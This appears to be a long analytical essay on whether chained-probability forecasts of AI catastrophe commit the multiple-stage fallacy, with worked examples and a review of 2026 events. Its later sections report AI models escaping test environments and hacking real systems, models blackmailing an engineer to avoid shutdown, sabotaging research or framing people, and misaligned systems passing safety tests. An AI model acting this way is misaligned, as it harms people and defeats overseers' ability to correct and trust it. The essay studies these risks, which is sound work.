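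This turns a dispute about method into one about how often a badly prepared civilisation survives anyway, which evidence can bear on. Carlsmith thought there was surely some chance of surviving with less than 20 years, and some chance that a "not-that-competent" research community could solve a fairly easy problem. Soares is much less hopeful about badly prepared civilisations. He expects ours to "squander" any warning it gets, and cites its failure to ban gain-of-function research (research that makes viruses more dangerous) after the coronavirus. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but he also pointed to the strong public reaction to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which did far less damage than the coronavirus.

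The philosopher Leonard Dung proposes much the same test in a commentary on Cappelen and colleagues' paper. He suggests estimating the chance of catastrophe twice, once by listing ways it could happen and once by listing ways humanity could survive. If the answers conflict, at least one of them is flawed. He treats the two answers as a lower and an upper bound, because either list may leave something out. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that their own list misses much. Read as bounds, Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe and the example's 22.5% chance of survival do not contradict each other, but they only place the chance of catastrophe between 5% and 77.5%, a range too wide to be very useful.

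Passing the test is also weaker evidence than failing it, because two estimates can add up to 100% and both be wrong. Soares's own quick figure of 77% for catastrophe and the 22.5% for survival add up to 99.5%. But if one person writes both lists, their results are likely to agree simply because that person already had an answer in mind.

Carlsmith objected in part, because he thinks some arguments are conjunctive by nature and that writing the opposite side as a conjunction would only obscure this. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. There is no need to describe your avoiding this as a conjunction. Soares agreed that arguments differ in this way, but he thinks that for AI, survival is the side that should be treated as conjunctive. He thinks Carlsmith's estimates of the risk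 are far too low, partly because Carlsmith treated survival as disjunctive.

Carlsmith is right about the shark, which limits what the symmetry shows. The same error can occur on both sides without being equally likely on both. Someone still has to argue from facts about AI that catastrophe, or survival, is the outcome with many requirements.

### Twenty-four changes and the image generators

The argument about the first critical try is most plainly open to the charge when it includes a number of changes, as in the version where two dozen things change at once. That version comes from an online dialogue between two invented characters, a pessimist and a doubter, in which the doubter asks whether this is an example of the multiple-stage fallacy.

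The doubter starts by supposing that the true chance of getting through is 90%. Someone who wants it to look hopeless splits it into 24 requirements and asks a listener for the probability of each. The listener says 95% every time, which already sounds generous, but multiplying those figures gives only 29%. To reach 90%, the listener would have to say about 99.6% every time, which few people would dare to do. The doubter takes the need for such extreme figures as a sign that the requirements are not really independent and that the split was a poor way to find the answer.

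The pessimist in the dialogue calls this a stupid question and doesn't answer it, though it deserved an answer. The calculation doesn't prove the pessimist wrong, since the chance of getting past 24 independent risks of 5% each would be about 29%. But it does show that the pessimist needs reasons, beyond the number of changes, to believe that each change carries a risk of around 5% and that getting past one does little to help with the others.

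The doubter also draws an analogy with programs that make pictures people enjoy. Before these existed, a sceptic could have argued that nobody would ever build one, because it would have to learn what hands look like, what birds look like, and which compositions and colours are pleasing, and human engineers cannot get so many separate things right on the first try. The makers of these programs did not have to solve these problems separately, because a program that learns a great deal about pictures in general gets better at hands and birds together.

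Readers of the dialogue had a good reply, which was that nobody got image generation right in one shot. The early generators produced crazy pictures, and engineers could improve them step by step because a bad picture does little harm. Failure on the first critical try is by definition not harmless, so the success of image generators is no evidence that people could succeed without harmless failures to learn from.

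The reply preserves the pessimists' main point, but it no longer relies on the number of requirements. If the image generators succeeded because people could fail harmlessly, then the 24 changes didn't make the critical try frightening. A program with a hundred requirements would be manageable if people could test them all. Yudkowsky's argument from space probes is therefore the stronger version, because it doesn't depend on a count. The remaining question is how much people can learn about dangerous systems from the harmless failures of weaker ones. The doubter has a reasonable case here too, since engineers do build machines on land that go on to work in the air or under water.

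### Surviving one year at a time

Harms calculates that a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence each year gives a 63% chance of doom over a century. This is the closest anyone at MIRI has come to accusing a pessimistic argument of the multiple-stage fallacy. Harms meant the calculation as a parody of an optimist's method, but by offering it as an example of the fallacy, he accepts that a chain of survival conditions can mislead in the same way as Silver's six stages.

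The example also shows that the problem can affect answers far from 50%. In most settings 99% is a very confident estimate, but as a yearly chance of survival over a century it is far too low for anyone who thinks that humanity will probably be fine. A 90% chance of surviving the century requires an average of about 99.9% a year. If the forecaster had asked about months, and again felt that 99% was about right, the chance of surviving the century would have come out below one in 100,000.

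Harms objects to general-purpose guesses here because breaking an event into stages is already a way of reasoning from the details of the case. The same objection applies to pessimists. To estimate the probability that an organisation's bureaucracy can tell real solutions from fake ones, they should imagine an organisation that has met the earlier conditions on Soares's list, not rely on a general impression of bureaucracies.

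Cappelen and colleagues make a serious argument that closely resembles the parody. They doubt that oversight can keep humanity safe for thousands of years, because every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human overseer or a shutdown switch, and small risks accumulate over many systems and years. A risk of one in a thousand each year would leave only about a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 years.

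They give reasons why the yearly risk would not fall away, whereas the imaginary forecaster in Harms's parody has no reason at all for 99% in 2093. They argue that researchers will go on building more powerful systems as long as the current ones are safe, and that old safety methods may not work on the new systems. They expect safety to fall behind now and then, even if it is usually ahead. Still, the argument depends heavily on new dangers continually cancelling what people learned from the old ones, and they acknowledge that the risks accumulate only to the extent that they are not perfectly correlated.

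### Overestimating the ways to fail

Lists of disasters are open to the opposite charge, which a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has called a kind of "reverse multiple-stage fallacy". If an event can happen in any of several mutually exclusive ways, its probability is the sum of theirs, so slightly overestimating each of many ways produces a very large total. If ten ways to fail each have a true chance of 3%, the total is 30%, but a forecaster who guesses 8% for each gets 80%.

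Overstating the chance of each disaster is the same mistake as understating the chance that each safeguard holds. If a forecaster gives a safeguard a 95% chance of holding when the true figure is 99.6%, they are giving it a 5% chance of failing when the true figure is 0.4%. The error is easier to catch when the forecaster adds up the chances of disaster. Someone who guesses 12% for each of ten mutually exclusive disasters gets a total of 120%, which is impossible, and has to revise the guesses. Someone who gives each of ten safeguards an 88% chance of holding and multiplies gets a 28% chance of survival, which is a possible probability and so doesn't reveal the error.

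The forum writer adds that people rarely do the calculation. They are more likely to say that the case for something "is disjunctive" and leave the overestimate implicit. Soares did something close to that in his 2022 post on ruin. He imagined a critic accusing him of "the dual fallacy", multiplying the lowish chances of several things going right as if they were independent. He did not make the explicit mistake, because he put the chance of survival above the product. But he gave no probabilities for the items, so readers can't tell whether he made the implicit one.

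The forum writer notes that a disjunctive argument commits the reverse fallacy only if someone has overestimated the probabilities of its parts. Harms writes that the story in which humans remain in power is "vulnerable from many directions", and that we should doubt that anyone has found them all. This is a fair objection to a forecast that treats its own five stages as the only way disaster could happen. But ten further routes to disaster with a chance of 0.1% each would add only about one percentage point to the risk, so the objection has little force until somebody shows that some of the missing routes are likely.

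## When does passing one stage make the next much more likely?

Suppose someone draws a hundred sweets from a jar in which every sweet is the same colour, equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance that all hundred are blue is 1/3, because if the first is blue, the rest must be too. Every factor after the first in the chain rule is therefore 1. Taken alone, each draw has a 1/3 chance of being blue, and a forecaster who multiplied those hundred chances together would get about 2 in 10^48.

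That product would be correct for a jar that mixed the three colours evenly, if the person put each sweet back before drawing again. Any one draw has a 1/3 chance of being blue from either jar, but the probability of the whole sequence also depends on how much the person can learn about the next draw from the last one. So a forecaster can give the right probability for every stage on its own and still be wrong about the whole by an enormous factor.

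### A worked example with six stages

Most real forecasts fall somewhere between the two jars. Suppose humanity has to pass six stages to survive, and the institutions in charge are competent with probability 20%. Competent institutions pass each stage with probability 95%, incompetent ones with probability 30%, and apart from that the stages are independent. The chance of passing any one stage, taken alone, is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 43%. Multiplying six of these gives about 0.6%. The true chance of passing all six is

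0.2 × 0.95^6 + 0.8 × 0.3^6 = 14.8%

which is more than twenty times as high.

| Stage | Chance that institutions are competent, given all earlier passes | Chance of passing this stage, given all earlier passes | True chance of passing every stage so far | Product of the separate 43% chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 44% | 59% | 25.3% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 71% | 76% | 19.3% | 8.0% |
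| 4 | 89% | 88% | 16.9% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 96% | 93% | 15.7% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 99% | 94% | 14.8% | 0.6% |

The institutions' competence stays the same throughout the table, but each pass is evidence that they are competent. Competent institutions are 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, times as likely to pass a stage as incompetent ones, so each pass multiplies the odds of competence by 3.2. Those odds start at 1 to 4, and after two passes competence is more likely than not. The chance of passing is 43% at the first stage, but by the sixth, given five earlier passes, it is 94%, which would seem rash to anyone who had started from 43%.

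The ratio of 3.2 causes the whole effect. If incompetent institutions passed each stage 80% of the time, passing would be weak evidence of competence. The chance of passing a single stage would then be 83%, and multiplying the chances for six stages would give 32.7%, compared with a true answer of 35.7%. Few forecasters would mind an error of that size. So before accusing anyone of the multiple-stage fallacy, it helps to ask how much more likely each success would be with the common factor than without it.

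### Soares on general competence

Soares relied on the same common factor when he answered an imagined critic who accused him of the "dual fallacy". He said that the ability to solve one of the problems is evidence of the ability to solve the others. He concluded that, however many problems he lists, his estimate of survival cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be.

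The example roughly supports him. With fifteen stages, about as many as the main conditions on his list, multiplying the 43% chances gives about 3 in a million, while the true figure is 9.3%. But his floor falls as stages are added. Nearly all of the chance of survival comes from competent institutions, which contribute 0.2 × 0.95^n for n stages, or 14.7% for six stages, 9.3% for fifteen and 1.5% for fifty. Their contribution would stay at 20% only if they never failed.

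Soares was talking about listing problems, though, and listing a problem does not create it. If the longer list only splits up difficulties the forecaster had already counted, each piece should get more than 95%, and the floor stays the same. It falls, as it should, only when the new items are dangers the forecaster had not allowed for.

A common factor such as competence also makes failures go together, and Soares thinks the evidence about competence is discouraging. He says that the US government responded to COVID by banning private tests, confiscating protective equipment that states had bought, and warning citizens not to use such equipment. He thinks most people working on alignment are not even trying to engage with the problems he considers lethal. He also doubts that a shock would help. After the 2012 presidential election, he saw pressure building among American voters and hoped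 it would push both parties somewhere more reasonable. He was right about the pressure, but the 2016 election did not turn out as he had hoped.

He suspects that people are hopeful mainly about the parts of the problem they know least. Technical people see that the technical work is in a poor state and assume that the policy people have their side under control, while the policy people assume the reverse. If he is right, averaging specialists' estimates for conditions in each other's fields will give figures that are too high, the opposite of the error in Silver's forecast.

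In the six-stage example, competent institutions fail at a comparable task 5% of the time and incompetent ones 70%, so a single failure would cut the chance that institutions are competent from 20% to under 2%. The pandemic is weaker evidence than that, because handling a virus and handling AI are different jobs done by different people, and competence is a matter of degree. It therefore doesn't justify immediately becoming very pessimistic about all six stages. Soares allows for competence to differ between tasks when he says that only one thing could defeat his whole argument, which is humanity quickly becoming much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

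Soares's position therefore depends much more on one number, the chance of competent institutions, than on fifteen. In the example, the chance of survival is below 10% only if the chance of competent institutions is below about 13.5%. A reader who puts the chance of competent institutions at 25% will get an 18% chance of survival. To bring that reader down to Soares's figure, the list would need to include an argument that competence is less likely, or a danger that even competent institutions would probably not survive.

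### The most that correlation can do

Correlation between conditions can raise the chance that all of them hold, but not above the chance of the least likely one. Soares's invented forecaster gave 50% to 20 years of preparation, 75% to easy alignment and 60% to a competent research culture. If these are the chances of each condition taken alone, multiplying them gives 22.5%, and correlation could raise that to at most 50%. Reaching 50% would require every future with 20 years of preparation to also have easy alignment and a competent research culture.

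Correlation can also lower the answer. The three chances of failure are 50%, 25% and 40%, which add up to 115%, so the failures could between them cover every possible future and leave no chance of survival. Based on these three figures alone, the chance of survival could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. If the forecaster had already conditioned the 75% and the 60% on the earlier items, 22.5% would need no correction.

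How far the estimate can rise towards 50% depends on whether the conditions share a cause. Carlsmith, in his exchange with Soares, said that how easy alignment is seems mostly unrelated to when AI arrives or how well civilisation responds. That is plausible, because the difficulty of alignment is largely a fact about machines, and competent governments cannot make a hard problem easy. Suppose the 20 years and the research culture are as strongly correlated as possible, but the ease of alignment is independent of both. The chance of survival is then at most 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%. So common factors could raise the forecaster's estimate by at most about two-thirds, a much smaller correction than in the six-stage example.

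Carlsmith advises finding the common factor and making it a separate premise. If Trump would win the primaries because he is a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate how likely he is to be one, and also allow for him winning even if he isn't. The 20% in the six-stage example is an estimate of this kind. It replaces five conditional probabilities that are hard to imagine with one question about institutions and a guess at how each kind of institution would perform. Carlsmith's candidates for AI included general incompetence and a fast takeoff, in which AI abilities rise steeply in a short time. He wanted to work on versions of his argument that use such factors and still leave a significant chance of catastrophe without them.

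The limit on conjunctions also helps pessimists. If one required condition has a 5% chance, survival has at most a 5% chance, however strongly the conditions are correlated, and no multiplication is needed. A pessimist who can defend a figure like that can rely on it and treat the rest of the list as background. Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try is closest to this form, because he claims that one change which no safe test can reproduce would probably be enough to defeat the developers. A pessimist who puts survival below 10%, but every single condition at 10% or higher, has the harder task of showing that the conditions often fail separately.

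### Successes that say little about the next stage

A reader of the dialogue about the 24 changes answered the doubter better than the pessimist in it did. Suppose a team building an AI system notices problem A and fixes it, then does the same with B and C. This record should make us think it less likely that the team will prevent problem D, because the team did not foresee A, B or C.

Suppose there are two equally common types of team, one that foresees 90% of problems and one that foresees 10%. With no record to go on, a team has a 50% chance of foreseeing its next problem. If three problems in a row take the team by surprise, that chance falls to about 10%, however well the team fixed them. If it had foreseen and prevented all three, the chance would be about 90%.

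The same reader conceded that if a team prevents every harmless problem before it arises, or if none arise because the system is well behaved, there is somewhat more reason to hope that the dangerous problems will go well too. So "the team has coped so far" is too vague to be a stage in a forecast, because fixing a fault after it appears is a different skill from foreseeing it, and only foresight helps on the first critical try.

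Passing a test is also poor evidence of safety when a dangerous system would pass it too. Yudkowsky's dialogue *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* illustrates this with Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated, a fraudulent investment company that pays early investors with money from later ones. The company's spokesman points out that everyone who has withdrawn money got back 144% of their investment after two years, and calls it pure observation that the next investors will too. An epistemologist replies that a fraudster would also repay the first investors, because the repayments attract more money. The repayments therefore do little to show whether the company is honest.

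Suppose an AI system has a 50% chance of being well aligned. A well-aligned system passes each safety test 99% of the time, and a misaligned one that knows what its testers want passes 95% of the time, so the ratio from the six-stage example is close to 1. Ten passes in a row raise the chance that the system is well aligned only from 50% to 60%. If a misaligned system would pass each test half the time, the same ten passes would raise it to 99.9%. The number of tests matters far less than whether a misaligned system would fail them, and testers can't learn that from the results.

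The same point also counts against treating a good record as worthless. Yudkowsky's epistemologist says that one has to ask which kind of manager is more common, given what is known about investment schemes. He doesn't claim that repayments prove fraud. Likewise, a pessimist who thinks a misaligned AI would pass every test needs independent grounds for thinking that misaligned systems are common, because passing the tests isn't evidence of that.

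The epistemologist adds that many such frauds begin with a relatively honest person whose first plan fails and who then starts hiding the losses. The early repayments may have been genuine. So a common factor can be present at one stage and gone by the next. If the competent institutions in the six-stage example had a 10% chance of becoming permanently incompetent between one stage and the next, the chance of passing all six would fall from 14.8% to 9.2%. The chance of passing the last stage, given the first five, would be 85% instead of 94%.

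Alex Lintz describes how this could happen with AI in *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* (2022). His three pillars are technical alignment, careful decisions about when to deploy a system, and coordination between those who could deploy one. In one of his scenarios, the US government dominates the field and shuts down any rival projects it finds, until voters elect a president who believes that an AI will be safe if its trainers are nice to it. In another, the leading companies form a well-run coalition far ahead of everyone else, and the government breaks it up for violating competition law. These scenarios are invented, so they aren't evidence of how often such things happen. But they show why "institutions are competent" may be several facts rather than one, since the companies in a coalition can have good judgement when the government doesn't.

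Lintz agrees with Soares that the pillars are correlated, and says that anyone who gives each pillar 10% should not multiply them to get one in a thousand. He adds a reason that doesn't depend on evidence: success on one pillar can cause success on another. If researchers found a foolproof way to read an AI's mind, deciding whether to deploy it would become easy, because anyone could see whether it was aligned. A forecaster who imagines the technical stage succeeding therefore has to ask how it succeeded, since a method that only its inventors can check would help much less with the deployment decision than one that anyone can check.

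### Stages that compete with each other

Some common factors help with one condition and hurt another. Lintz thinks that having more developers makes coordination harder but might speed up technical work. Having only ten years until AGI leaves less time for research, but probably also means fewer developers to coordinate. Suppose it is equally likely that there will be few developers or many. With few, coordination has an 80% chance of success and technical work has a 20% chance. With many, these chances are reversed. Each has a 50% chance overall, so multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed, but the actual chance is 16%. In this example, multiplying overstates the chance of survival.

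The most obvious resource that the conditions for survival share is time. On Soares's list, the best-placed organisation has to fit several tasks into a single lead. Suppose its lead is four years and it has two tasks to do one after the other, each of which takes one, two or three years with equal probability. Either task alone would certainly fit into the lead, but the chance that both fit is only two in three. If the first task takes one year, the second is sure to fit, but if the first takes three, the chance that the second fits falls to one in three. A forecaster who assumes that the organisation completes the first task should therefore also ask how much of the lead is left.

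The longer people hold back, the less willing they may be to continue. In another of Lintz's scenarios, the US has shut down every competing project and is holding back its own AGI until researchers know how to align it. After a decade without a solution, and under public pressure, the head of the laboratory decides that he is fairly sure the system is safe, and he is wrong. The ten years of successful coordination were part of the reason the decision went badly. Lintz also describes a standoff between the US and China that holds for fifty years and ends well, so the effect isn't inevitable. It depends on whether people get used to holding back or come to resent it.

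Dependence between stages can make survival more or less likely than multiplying separate estimates suggests. Survival is more likely when the conditions depend on general competence, and less likely when they compete for the same few years. Soares's list contains both kinds of condition, but his answer to the critic discusses only general competence.

### Trusting whoever saw it coming

The forum writer aront argues in *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) that people who condition on earlier stages usually forget to revise their opinion of other forecasters. Someone who breaks an AI catastrophe into stages usually does so because somebody else thinks the catastrophe is likely. If the first few stages then happen against the forecaster's expectations, this is evidence against the forecaster's picture of the world and for that of the people who predicted the stages, so the forecaster should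 trust them more about the next one.

aront, who also reports that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave correlated answers to its different premises, thinks this neglected trust explains most of the multiple-stage fallacy. The post compares it to a trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, on Walmart on Tuesday and on Pfizer on Wednesday. The trader ought to hesitate before betting against the market on Boeing on Thursday, even if the reasons for the four bets have nothing to do with one another. Three losses do not teach the trader anything about how to value Boeing. They only suggest that the market knows better.

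The adjustment is difficult because a forecaster can imagine learning that a rival's predictions keep coming true without knowing the rival's reasons. It is much easier to revise an opinion in response to a reason than to a track record, so people who work through a list of stages by thinking hard about each one will tend to leave the track record out.

Soares and Carlsmith had already agreed on much of this in their earlier exchange. Soares said that the future often surprises us, so if it matches the first stages on someone's list, the process that produced the list had probably got something right. Carlsmith accepted this and applied it to his own absurd prediction of a lottery win followed by lightning and a shark. If you do win the lottery just before New Year's Day, he said, you should start to take the person who predicted it very seriously. His best candidate for a factor linking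 the difficulty of alignment to the other premises was that Yudkowsky is right about things in general. He also offered a two-line version of the argument, with one line for the probability of AGI by 2070 and the next for the probability that the people at MIRI are right about what would follow.

The probabilities Carlsmith and Soares gave for Carlsmith's six premises can be used to calculate the size of the effect, although Soares's were off the cuff. Suppose a reader starts with 90% trust in Carlsmith's numbers and 10% in Soares's. Soares gave the first four premises about a 73% chance of all being true, and Carlsmith about 14%. If all four come true, the reader's trust in Soares's numbers should rise from 10% to 37%. The reader should then give the fifth premise, that the problem grows until humanity has lost nearly all its power, a probability of 61%, where Carlsmith gave it 40%. The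 reader's starting estimate for all six premises is 11.5%, more than double Carlsmith's 5%, and most of it comes from the 10% trust in Soares's numbers.

aront supports the argument with a result about logical inductors, which are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. If a simple process keeps producing statements, and the reasoner supposes that all of those so far are true, it comes to trust the next one, even when the statements have no logical connection. The result describes what happens in the long run, so it doesn't settle how much trust three or four successes should earn.

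A track record is also weaker evidence when someone picks the forecaster after seeing the results. If a thousand people guess three coin tosses, about 125 will get all three right, but that is no reason to trust their guesses about the fourth. This is less of a problem here, because the forecaster knows from the start whose list of stages it is. Track records are also harder to interpret when forecasters can make their own predictions come true. Carlsmith gives the example of a chief executive with a very detailed plan for the company's success, whose early steps may go well partly because the executive has the power to push them through.

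The argument weakens the pessimist's case when it is applied to a list of conditions for survival. Suppose a reader has 90% trust in a pessimist who gives each condition a 40% chance and 10% trust in an optimist who gives each an 85% chance. The reader initially gives the first condition a 44.5% chance. If humanity meets three of the conditions, the reader should trust the two about equally and give the fourth a 63% chance. Soares makes a similar adjustment when he says that he would be fairly optimistic about misuse if humanity had cleared all his other hurdles.

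A condition can shift trust in this way only if the two sides disagree about it. Carlsmith gave an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build powerful AI, and Soares gave 100%, so learning that there are should barely change how much anyone trusts either man. They disagreed far more about the fifth premise, which Carlsmith put at 40% and Soares at 95%. It would be false if governments got the problem under control after the first serious damage, which has a 60% chance on Carlsmith's estimate and 5% on Soares's. If that happened, a reader who had trusted both men equally should put about 92% of that trust in Carlsmith.

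## What do events since 2022 show about whether the conditions are met together?

By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of Silver's six stages, so anyone could check the forecast against results. Soares's 2022 list is harder to check, because its conditions have no dates or probabilities and most of them can't be settled until somebody builds AGI. Still, enough had happened by early December 2026 to grade five of them provisionally.

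| Condition from Soares's list | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Alignment researchers are central to building advanced AI | True at Anthropic, less clear at OpenAI |
| A leading developer has enough time | False so far |
| Developers notice warning signs and act on them | They notice, but act only in part |
| Governments do not get in the way | Undecided |
| The technology does not leak | Partly false |

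### Alignment staff and time

One forum writer who replied to Soares thought that alignment researchers basically had the central role Soares wanted for them. That looks right at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its alignment researchers design training methods, data and practice environments for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Alignment* page. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they have applied their techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. By contrast, in February 2026 OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team, which it had created to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity (Axios, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026). This is weak evidence that alignment researchers lack a central role there, because a company can close one team and carry on the work elsewhere.

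Having enough time is the condition furthest from being met. Soares thought it very likely required either a lead of several years or rivals who were all cautious and friendly. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic looks several years ahead of the other, and both spent 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public.

AI companies have not been reliably cautious together either. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused a request from the US Defense Department on safety grounds. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) concluded that when one company refuses, another is likely to step in.

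In August the roles reversed. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached a "critical", or dangerous, level of skill at attacking computer systems. That same week Anthropic said its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About three weeks after the delay became public, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the critical level and that it would soon release the model broadly anyway. It would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI showed some caution, but the delay was much shorter than the years Soares had in mind.

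The companies seem to want more time if they could all have it. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while, but the limits have not been adopted.

### Warning signs

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI's agents had hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.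 A source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in how the laboratories think about scaling up safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

So people are noticing the signs, at least when they are this visible. Soares also expected that those people might need a lot of influence inside their organisations, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Many employees no longer believe that their companies can safely release their strongest models, which have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

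The companies have partly responded. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security. But companies may also hold models back for reasons other than caution. Anthropic had no plans in August to release a model it called "Model 2", and it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Its staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson later said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

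In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence. A person quoted in Fortune's (2026) coverage of the resignation said that concern rises with seniority, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If senior staff are worried and the work continues, awareness is probably not the condition that is missing.

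### Governments and leaks

Governments have changed more than anyone else in the past year. In February, Axios judged that AI insiders' worries hardly registered in the White House or Congress. A draft bill in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senators had proposed an AI kill switch and a ban on superintelligence, but neither proposal had a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

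By December there were three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. A White House body, the SI Force, has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

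In an old comment on the version of the list that Soares posted as So8res, RAB objected that it left out one way things could go well, in which a warning is followed by a huge effort to avert disaster. Soares thought such hopes were wishful. The events of 2026 fall somewhere between the two views. American politicians went from near-indifference to three detailed bills in ten months, but Congress has passed none of them, and 18 months is a long delay at the current pace of AI.

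It is also unclear whether governments will obstruct a solution or supply one. The Defense Department penalised a company for refusing on safety grounds, which is close to the erratic behaviour Soares feared. But a law limiting the growth of capabilities would give every American developer more time, and so could help with two of his conditions.

On leaks, three US security agencies issued an advisory in September accusing six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on some of the stronger model's ability without anyone stealing its design. A company can therefore lose part of its lead just by selling access to its product. This is milder than the leaks Soares described, because the rival does not get the leader's unpublished insights or unreleased models. Some insiders want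 the companies to keep their strongest models to themselves and sell only products built with them. That would make distillation harder, but it would also leave fewer outsiders able to test what the models can do.

### Reading a mixed record

It is much harder to draw a conclusion from a mixed record than from Trump's four straight passes. In the earlier six-stage example, a pass multiplies the odds of competent institutions by 3.2, but a failure divides them by 14, so it takes three passes to outweigh one failure.

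Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that the institutions in charge of AI are competent. If she counts alignment staff, warning signs and governments as passes and time as a failure, the chance rises to 36%. If she counts staff and warning signs as passes, time and leaks as failures, and leaves governments undecided, it falls to about 1%. Both ways of grading are defensible. The result depends almost entirely on how she grades the doubtful cases, and the example's pass rates are invented.

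We can't tell from the record whether the conditions tend to succeed or fail together, either. In the same example, the chance of exactly two passes out of four is 21%. If the stages were independent, each with the same 43% chance of a pass, it would be 36%. Two passes and two failures therefore favour independence by only 1.7 to 1. To measure a correlation, we would need to observe many civilisations, some competent and some not, and we can observe only one.

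It is easier to identify a cause that affects several conditions than to measure how correlated the conditions are. Commercial rivalry has hurt three of the five conditions. It shortens the time each developer has, gives executives a reason to go ahead despite their staff's warnings, and pushes companies to sell access to models that rivals can then distil. This common factor is narrower than the general competence Soares wrote about, and more hopeful, because a rule that slowed all the leading developers could ease all three problems even if nobody became more competent. The rule would not help much against developers in countries that ignored it.

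### The belief underneath the list

Most of these conditions matter only if alignment is hard. If ordinary training reliably produced well-meaning systems, developers would need little extra time, and a leak would mostly give a rival another well-meaning system. The remaining danger would be people misusing these systems. A reader who agrees with Soares that alignment is hard has pointed out that many of his scenarios for ruin assume this, and that this makes his argument less disjunctive than it looks.

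Suppose there is a 70% chance that alignment is hard, and that humanity has a 5% chance of surviving if it is hard and an 80% chance if it is easy. The overall chance of survival is 27.5%. If news about the race between companies cuts the chance of surviving the hard case from 5% to 1%, the total falls only to about 25%. If instead some experiment raises the chance that alignment is hard from 70% to 85%, the total falls to about 16%. Anyone who is unsure how hard alignment is should therefore care more about evidence on that than about whether the listed conditions are being met. The conditions matter much more to someone as convinced as Soares that alignment is hard, because the easy case adds little to their estimate.

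### Does solving one alignment problem help with the next?

Counting the separate problems would be one way to find out how hard alignment is. If a fix for one kind of misbehaviour carries over to others, developers face fewer problems than a long list suggests. The makers of image generators also faced fewer problems than such a list would suggest.

Bad behaviour, at least, can spread from one area to others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a chosen set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the examples showed a user asking for insecure code for a class. It apparently depended on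 what the code implied about the character writing it, so different kinds of misbehaviour seem to share something like a common factor inside the model.

Bad behaviour can also survive attempts to remove it. Developers often train a new model on answers written by another model, the teacher. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that deleting the answers that show an unwanted trait works surprisingly poorly at keeping that trait out of the new model. One trait they studied at Google DeepMind was a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with those of a different teacher removed the blackmail, while deleting the same prompts did not. They still do not know which features of the data carry the trait.

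Good behaviour spreads too, but whether it does depends on how developers produce it. Kutasov and colleagues started from a case where it failed to spread. Anthropic had given Claude 4 nearly all of its safety training in ordinary conversations, and the training did not carry over when the model acted on its own with software tools. In fictional dilemmas, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of such behaviour across these tests was 22%.

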